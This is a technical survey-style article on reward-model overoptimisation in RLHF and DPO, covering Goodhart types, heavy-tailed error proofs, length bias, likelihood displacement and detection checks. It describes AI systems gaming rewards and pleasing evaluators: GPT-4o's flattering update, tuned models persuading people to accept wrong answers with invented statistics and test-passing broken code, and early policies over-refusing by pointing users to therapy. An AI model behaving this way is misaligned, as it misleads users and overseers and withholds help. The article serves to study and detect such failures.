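| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 | 3.90 |

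At first the policy improves by dropping the middling response. After that, it can gain reward only by shifting from the good response to the bad one, which scores 0.02 higher. As $\beta$ falls from 0.03 to 0.002, mean quality drops by more than half while mean reward rises by 0.02, a change that would look like a harmless plateau on a training graph.

The example has only three responses and invented numbers, but the mechanism is general. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same account and adds that superficial features dominate the reward model's score on text that its training data barely covered.

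### Errors near the top of the scale

The exponential factor also determines which of a reward model's mistakes matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, rank the starting policy's responses by true quality from 0 to 1, so that a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The reward model rearranges this ranking. If $g(u)$ is the true quality of the response that the reward model places at position $u$, the tuned policy's mean quality is

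$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so the policy moves equally far whether the ranking is right or wrong.

Consider one reward model that reverses the order of the worst half of responses and another that reverses the best half. Each gets a pair wrong only when both responses come from its reversed half, which happens a quarter of the time, so both have an accuracy of 75%. The formula gives these results for mean quality, which here is also the chance of beating a random response from the starting policy:

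| KL (nats) | Perfect ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The policy soon does as well as with a perfect ranking if only the order of the worst half of responses is reversed. If the best half is reversed instead, the policy improves briefly and then drifts back towards 0.5, which means no improvement on the starting policy. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases. The theorem assumes that responses of equal quality always get equal scores, so it leaves out random scatter. But the weight $e^{u/\beta}$ depends on the reward model's ranking, so a bad response ranked at the top does more harm than a good one ranked there in slightly the wrong order.

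Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer to one prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model checked each response against them to produce the reward. To improve a rubric, the team showed GPT-4.1 two responses from other models and asked it to turn their differences into new criteria. "Good" responses came from a small, fast model and "great" ones from stronger models.

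The table shows how often each kind of rubric matched GPT-4.1's own preference on pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker model. The last column gives the tuned policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

| Rubric | Accuracy, stronger pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
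| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined on four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The initial rubrics often couldn't separate two strong answers, and ties counted as errors, so their 40.3% accuracy doesn't mean they were worse than guessing. One great pair improved accuracy mainly on the stronger responses, and it helped the policy more than one good pair did. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains for much longer.

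The last two rows don't fit the theory perfectly, since the rubrics with the best accuracy on strong pairs didn't produce the best policy. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results. But the policies' scores also rose on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the last kind, so the policies didn't improve only by GPT-4.1's criteria.

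### When the errors have heavy tails

In the examples so far, scores have an upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens when a reward model occasionally gives an enormous score by mistake. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0$$

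"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy scores of the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a policy with mean proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the starting policy below $\varepsilon$. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy has almost the same mean quality as the starting policy. Mean proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while almost all of the gain is error.

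The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$, raise the probability of responses that score above $t$ to $1/t$, and leave everything else in proportion. These responses score at least $t$, so they add about one point or more to the mean. The KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac1t\,\log\frac{1/t}{P(X>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/P(X>t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty for the extra point approaches zero as $t$ rises. The table gives this penalty for three kinds of tail.

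| Probability of a score above $t$ | KL at $t=100$ | KL at $t=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy) | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Standard Gaussian (light) | 50 | 5,000 |

A policy of this kind would give an absurdly overrated answer once in 10,000 times and ordinary answers otherwise. Raising the probability of the overrated answer from $1/t$ to $c/t$ makes it add $c$ points, and the penalty still goes to zero as $t$ grows, so the reward has no limit.

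The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would increase both reward and divergence. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can then gain reward only by getting more of it from the same amount of divergence.

The result requires heavy-tailed error and light-tailed quality, but the two don't have to be independent. It doesn't apply when the reward has an upper limit, as with a judge's verdict of +1 or −1. Strictly speaking, it also doesn't apply when response length is limited, because a finite number of responses has a highest score. In practice, the result is still relevant if scores look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach.

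Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly Gaussian. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify, but no policy starts from random strings. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points of mean reward. The search found no sign of the catastrophe in the theorem, but it can't rule out worse cases because it covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

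If reward models have light tails, something other than heavy-tailed error must explain why quality falls. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They conclude that errors probably depended on quality in the experiments where gold reward fell, although they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

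A general result from Gans shows how that dependence works. Leaving out the weighting constants, tuning multiplies the share of responses at quality level $q$ by

$$e^{q/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{z/\beta}\mid q\big]$$

where $z$ is the error in the score. If the errors at each level are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma(q)$, this equals $\exp\big(q/\beta+\sigma(q)^2/2\beta^2\big)$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the second term grows faster than the first. Hard optimisation therefore favours whatever quality level the reward model scores most erratically, even if its errors at that level average zero.

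Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model of this kind. Quality follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but for responses within one standard deviation of the average, it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. Responses that score above 1 then have an average quality of 0.74, and those that score above 3 have an average quality of only 0.34, because most of them are ordinary responses with a lucky error. (The paper gives 0 as the limit under ever stricter selection. The limit is actually 1, the top of the noisy band, but quality still stops improving.)

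### Which kind of error is it?

These are all cases of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues sort them into four types, using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification. In regressional cases, the score contains independent noise, so the selected responses are good, but not as good as their scores suggest. In extremal cases, a relationship between score and quality that held in the training data no longer holds outside it. In causal cases, the score depends on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. In adversarial cases, the policy manipulates the measure.

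Extremal and causal explanations are hard to tell apart. For example, longer answers may be better up to 300 words and worse beyond that, which would be extremal. Or well-informed writers may tend to write more, and padding an answer would add nothing, which would be causal. A team that sees reward and length rise together can't tell which is happening without reading the answers.

The classification is most useful for choosing a remedy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal errors. If they are right, collecting new preference pairs from the current policy and retraining the reward model should help, because the policy's responses will no longer be rare in its data. Their formula for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of the benefit. Splitting a run of length $d$ into $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, gives a total gain of

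$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(a-b\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,\big(a-b\log d+b\log k\big)$$

With the earlier values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, retraining once halfway through a run to 20 nats would raise the gain in gold reward from 1.8 to 3.0. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Even then, retraining wouldn't remove the regressional part of the error, which affects the coefficient $a$.

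### Longer answers

Of the things that inflate reward, length is the easiest to measure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to tune 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with upvotes as the preference label. RLCD contains dialogues with synthetic labels, because a language model wrote one response to be better and the other to be worse.

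To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers sorted responses from before and after tuning into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each bin. The rest of the increase came from the policy writing longer responses.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens, before and after | Total reward gain | Gain within bins | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
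| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% is less certain than it looks, because few WebGPT responses from before and after tuning were similar enough in length to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, which held WebGPT responses to about 120 tokens, the share of the reward gain not due to length was 15%. It was 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. The Stack policy started close to the maximum length, so it had less room to gain reward by writing longer responses.

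Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs only for approaching a target length. A panel of language model judges compared the resulting policies with the fine-tuned model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight responses from the fine-tuned model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

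A reward based only on length, with no information about content, produced almost the same win rates as a trained reward model. One explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the judges were biased towards length. But this can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the judges preferred the responses of the policy trained on length to the longest of eight sampled responses, which were longer. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and rambling, so the policy had to add content to make its responses longer. Some of the extra length may therefore have been a real improvement, even though training used no model of human preferences.

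The preference data favoured long answers only slightly. The longer response was preferred in 56% of pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Yet among responses to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Most training pairs were hard to learn from, and the models' predictions on them stayed uncertain. Their confident correct predictions were mostly on pairs where the longer response was preferred, and their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter one was.

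Removing the imbalance from the data only partly worked. For Stack, it eliminated the correlation and produced a policy that wrote shorter answers and beat the standard one in 57% of comparisons, although the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%. For WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. For RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

These models are small and old, but most of the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 models still show the bias on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. In a 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues call exploiting surface features the most common form of reward hacking, and list verbosity and sycophancy among the typical patterns.

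### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is harder to measure than length, and its best-known case comes from a product rather than an experiment. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, in a description reproduced in lennxa's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company soon withdrew the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

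OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that offline evaluations before release generally looked good, especially those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, where a small share of users got the new version while others kept the old one, those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

The contrary evidence came from OpenAI's expert testers. Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing, though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update anyway. In *2nd May 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued that the biggest mistake in the episode was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions. OpenAI came to much the same view, writing in a passage quoted in *OpenAI admits it screwed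 up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other metrics.

OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

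This is a company's account of its own mistake. It includes no reward curves or win rates, and the company says only that user feedback "likely" contributed, so it is weaker evidence of a cause than a controlled experiment. It is still good evidence about the tests. The A/B test measured real users' reactions to the actual policy, which is closer to what a team wants to know than perplexity, reward-model accuracy or mean reward. But it did not reveal the problem, because people can enjoy a flattering answer when they read it and be worse off for relying on it.

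### Wrong answers that persuade

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with factual answers and computer programs. They ran a controlled experiment on two tasks where they could independently check whether the model's output was correct. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

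The researchers tuned the question-answering model with PPO twice, once against a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and once against a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

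People then judged answers from before and after tuning without knowing which model had written them. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
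|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After tuning, the models' answers were correct barely more often than before, so most of the rise in approval came from evaluators accepting wrong answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise.

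The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before tuning, the model's arguments for a wrong option were often easy to reject because they contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After tuning, it argued consistently, quoted selectively from the passage and invented plausible statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, but they often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the tuned model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untuned model's passed 58%. The evaluator approved the tuned model's program and rejected the other after a single test.

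The evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The result could also occur without the model intending to deceive anyone. If a reward model or a simple test can't distinguish a convincing wrong answer from a right one, training reinforces both, and a convincing wrong answer is often easier to produce. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

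The time limits matter, because people with an hour for each program would presumably catch more errors. The models were also small, and the evaluators gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of comparing two answers. But Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that preference data often comes from anonymous users who spend a minute or less on each judgement, so even three minutes is comparatively long.

The programming reward also shows the problem with judging reward models by their agreement with people, which is the usual measure. The flawed reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Passing the full set of tests, which is what the task actually required, had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts, so the flawed reward scored higher on this measure than correctness did.

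The gap between reward and quality therefore has two parts:

$$\text{reward}-\text{quality}=(\text{reward}-\text{raters' judgement})+(\text{raters' judgement}-\text{quality})$$

More labels and larger reward models can shrink the first part. Held-out preference accuracy measures only that part, and a win rate from the same kind of rater, working under the same conditions, also misses the second part. The second part shrinks only if the judgements improve, for example because raters have more time, know the subject or can check the facts.

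How much the second part matters depends on what people are judging. Readers' reactions come close to defining quality when the question is which of two birthday greetings is more charming. But a reader's first reaction is only evidence of whether a summary is accurate or advice will turn out well, and a policy trained on such reactions can learn to produce them without writing accurate summaries or giving good advice.

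## Accuracy and reward figures when there is no separate reward model

Many teams tune on preference pairs without training a reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Frick and colleagues used for the policies in their blind vote. DPO training logs still show a reward, an accuracy and a margin, but all three come from the policy's own probabilities.

### How a policy doubles as a reward model

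DPO starts from the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty, $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's. That leaves a loss that a team can minimise by adjusting the policy directly:

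$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$$

Each of the two terms is a response's implicit reward. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists four figures that the open-source training library logs: the average implicit reward of the chosen responses, the average for the rejected ones, the average difference between them (the margin), and how often the chosen response has the higher reward (the accuracy). Before training, the policy is identical to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is 0.69.

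### The same margin from different changes

Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, very different changes to the policy can produce the same loss. With $\beta=0.1$, each of the following changes gives a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.13, and the pair counts as correct.

| Change in log-probability, preferred response | Change, rejected response | Implicit rewards | Preferred response is now |
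|---|---|---|---|
| +10 nats | −10 nats | 1 and −1 | 22,000 times more likely |
| 0 | −20 nats | 0 and −2 | as likely as before |
| −10 nats | −30 nats | −1 and −3 | 22,000 times less likely |

In the last row, both responses have become less probable, so other responses must have become more probable, but the loss doesn't show which ones.

A 10-nat drop, which makes a response about 22,000 times less likely, may be less serious than it sounds. Over a response of 200 tokens, it is 0.05 nats per token, so each token becomes about 5% less likely on average. A 200-token answer can be worded in a great many ways, and the probability may have moved to other wordings that are just as good.

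### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The researchers trained small models with DPO on one prompt at a time to see where the probability went. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

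| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

The first case is harmless, since only the capital letter changed. In the other cases, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made an opposite answer more likely.

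The cause is how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and a DPO step pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, as a simplification, that each vector is a single number measuring agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, which points towards "Yes". If the model starts with probabilities of 10% for "Yes", 85% for "No" and 5% for "Never", a push of size 2 in that direction changes them to 86.4%, 13.5% and 0.1%. "No" has gained 2 nats relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

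For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the model's internal vectors. If $a$ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and $b$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is $\langle a,b\rangle-\|a\|^2$, which is higher when the model represents the two responses more similarly. On subsets of UltraFeedback, higher scores were associated with larger falls in the preferred responses' probability, and on the lowest-scoring subsets that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the falls.

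The most serious case came from training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and refusals counted as better than compliance. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests outside the training set. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop.

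Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. Let $t$ be a response's current probability divided by its starting probability. The KL penalty is then the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,t\log t$ over all responses, which is smallest when every $t$ is 1. But the same DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset, and each of those terms is smallest at $t=1/e$. Under this narrower penalty, if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policy cuts every response in the data to at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its starting probability.

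### Whether a falling preferred reward is a bad sign

Displacement is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, on test data as well as in training. Some cases are milder. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies a model that handles images and text, the reward for preferred responses rose and then fell back to about +2, while the reward for rejected responses fell to −25. Almost all of the margin of 27 came from the rejected responses, but the preferred ones were still more likely than at the start.

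A negative preferred reward is often what one should expect. Teams usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so these resemble samples from it. In that case, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_c}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\Big]\approx-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

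The right-hand side is zero before training and negative for any policy that differs from the reference. In the paper's experiments on summaries, win rates rose at first as this quantity fell, and declined only later.

The preferred reward seems more useful where few answers are acceptable. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for an agent that calls software tools. The best checkpoint was easier to identify by whether the preferred reward stayed positive than by margin or accuracy. A correct tool call has few good paraphrases, so when training makes it less likely, a mistake probably becomes more likely.

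A model can get worse at some tasks even when the preferred reward is stable. A common remedy for displacement is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and preference pairs about financial filings, most of which favoured long analytical answers. The preferred reward stayed almost flat, and over 96% of the margin came from making rejected responses less likely. Accuracy at extracting fields from a filing hardly changed, but accuracy fell by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories, a task that requires a one-label answer. Yuan ran no comparison without the added loss, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

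### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

The accuracy in a DPO log measures how often the preferred response has gained more than the rejected one relative to the reference policy. This differs from ranking accuracy, the term Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* for how often the policy is more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one.

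Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. After some training with $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives them −57 and −54. The implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.4, so the pair is logged as correct, yet the policy is still about 20 times more likely to write the rejected response. To make the preferred response more likely, training must produce a reward margin above $0.1\times10=1$, which means a loss below about 0.31. If the reference gap had been 50 nats instead of 10, the loss would have to fall below about 0.007.

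Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for well-regarded chat models of the time. They also used the shares of raters who preferred each response to calculate the ranking accuracy each model would have achieved if training had optimised its objective perfectly. The table gives results on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset with several raters per pair. The last column is the median over a range of values of $\beta$.

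| Model | Ranking accuracy | Using average log-probability per token | Ranking accuracy under perfect optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The first column is below that partly because longer responses have lower total probability and the preferred response is usually longer. Even perfect optimisation doesn't always reach 100%, because it multiplies the reference model's odds for the preferred response by only $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer that response. If $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$, this adds 8.5 nats to the log-odds, which is not enough to overturn the 10-nat lead in the example.

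In practice, training stops long before that optimum. The researchers tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and tracked 1,000 of its training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening margins, especially on pairs already in the right order.

Low ranking accuracy doesn't mean that these chat models write badly, because what they write for users is almost never either response in a test pair. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. High reward accuracy also doesn't make a policy a good substitute for a reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than separately trained reward models in tests with models of 2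 to 7 billion parameters.

### Win rate as training continues

To measure win rate in the Pythia run, GPT-4 judged 500 responses at successive checkpoints. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's parameters were still close to their starting values. Further from the start, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving at that point, so checking it for overfitting would not have revealed the drop in win rate.

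*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests three sizes of Pythia model, three direct methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$. The task was again summarising Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rate generally rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the constraint was weak, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the first epoch. Win rate fell less for larger models, and there was little or no decline for the largest model trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

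Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, which is essentially their formula for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiments therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't show which of the two formulas describes the curve.

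Longer answers don't fully explain the decline. When the researchers added a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training, win rate still fell at high divergence, possibly by more than it did without the penalty. The logged figures were little help in finding the best policies. For DPO and SLiC, implicit reward accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both.

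DPO doesn't score new responses, so a reward model's mistakes on them can't explain the decline. The paper's explanation is that preference pairs don't determine how much probability a policy gives to responses outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at the start, and the data contain only the first two, each preferred to the other once. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two has the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that gives each of them 0.1% and the third response 99.8%.

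Sampling new pairs from the current policy narrows this gap, but a lower loss still doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an example with new pairs in which a policy with a DPO loss of 0.51 wins 54% of comparisons with the original model, while one with a loss of 0.78 wins 67%.

Newer experiments confirm the decline, but its size varies between them. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the Reddit summaries with a very weak constraint, $\beta=0.01$. Judged by GPT-4, the tuned model beat the untuned one 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% lost more in every later epoch. A modified loss, designed to resist displacement, kept the win rate at about 51% throughout, so it prevented the decline but produced little improvement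 over the untuned model.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a newer 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, dialogue data and GPT-5.2 as the judge. DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs again kept rising after its win rate had peaked, so accuracy overstated the benefit of longer training. It also understated the benefit of more data, because it stopped improving once the training set included about half of the available pairs, while win rate kept improving.

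In a comparison run with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reward and win rate rose together throughout. This fits the view in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) that direct methods are more prone to overoptimisation. But the GRPO run may have stopped before its win rate peaked, and at low KL divergence DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO for the same divergence. DPO's win rate can also fall only slightly after its peak. In a run that He and colleagues used to compare training costs, it peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%.

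The win rates in these training curves all come from language-model judges. Frick and colleagues collected human votes on DPO policies, but only on one finished policy per reward model, so their results can't show at what point in training people's preference would have peaked.

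## Checks that show when the numbers have stopped tracking quality

A team can't run a full human evaluation at every checkpoint, but less expensive checks can show whether a rising reward still means better answers. Each check compares the reward with some other judgement of the answers. The more independent that judgement is of the reward model, the more informative the check is, and usually the more expensive.

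### Scores from a second reward model

A team can check for over-optimisation with scores it already has, by comparing its policy's rewards with the scores that the reward model gives to responses in its preference data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison. On ordinary requests, the policy's rewards were well within the range of the data. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, they had reached the upper tail, where the reward model had few training examples. A single average over all prompts would have hidden this difference. Many of the project's earlier policies had told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure, and the researchers concluded that they had over-optimised those policies for harmlessness.

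To check whether high scores reflected better responses, the team split its preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It tuned policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and scored their responses with the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the held-back reward model gave lower scores in every case. Larger reward models were more robust.

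Each reward model has its own arbitrary zero point, so the researchers first subtracted its average score on a common set of responses. Splitting the data makes both reward models slightly worse. Halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, according to the project's own fit for its helpfulness data.

The main weakness, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge, is that both reward models may make the same mistakes. Suppose each score is the sum of the true reward, an error that both reward models share and an error of its own, all independent and Gaussian, with variances $V_T$, $V_S$ and $V_O$. If optimisation raises the training reward model's score by one point, the expected gains are

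$$\text{held-back score: }\frac{V_T+V_S}{V_T+V_S+V_O},\qquad \text{true reward: }\frac{V_T}{V_T+V_S+V_O}$$

With variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the training score rises by 1.0, the held-back score by 0.8 and the true reward by 0.5. The gap between the two reward models is only 0.2, even though the training score overstates the improvement by 0.5. A gap is therefore good evidence of a problem, but its absence is only weak reassurance.

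Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how closely reward models agree. At each of three sizes, they trained five copies of a T5 language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each copy. Within a size, all 25 reward models had nearly the same held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of under one point on two sets of human preferences. But two reward models from different copies ranked different responses first, out of the same 16, more than half the time. When one reward model was used to select the best of several responses, reward models from the same copy scored that response much higher than reward models from other copies did. A held-back reward model should therefore come from a different base model if possible. The two reward models in the 2022 experiment had the same pretraining data, so that experiment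 may have understated the problem.

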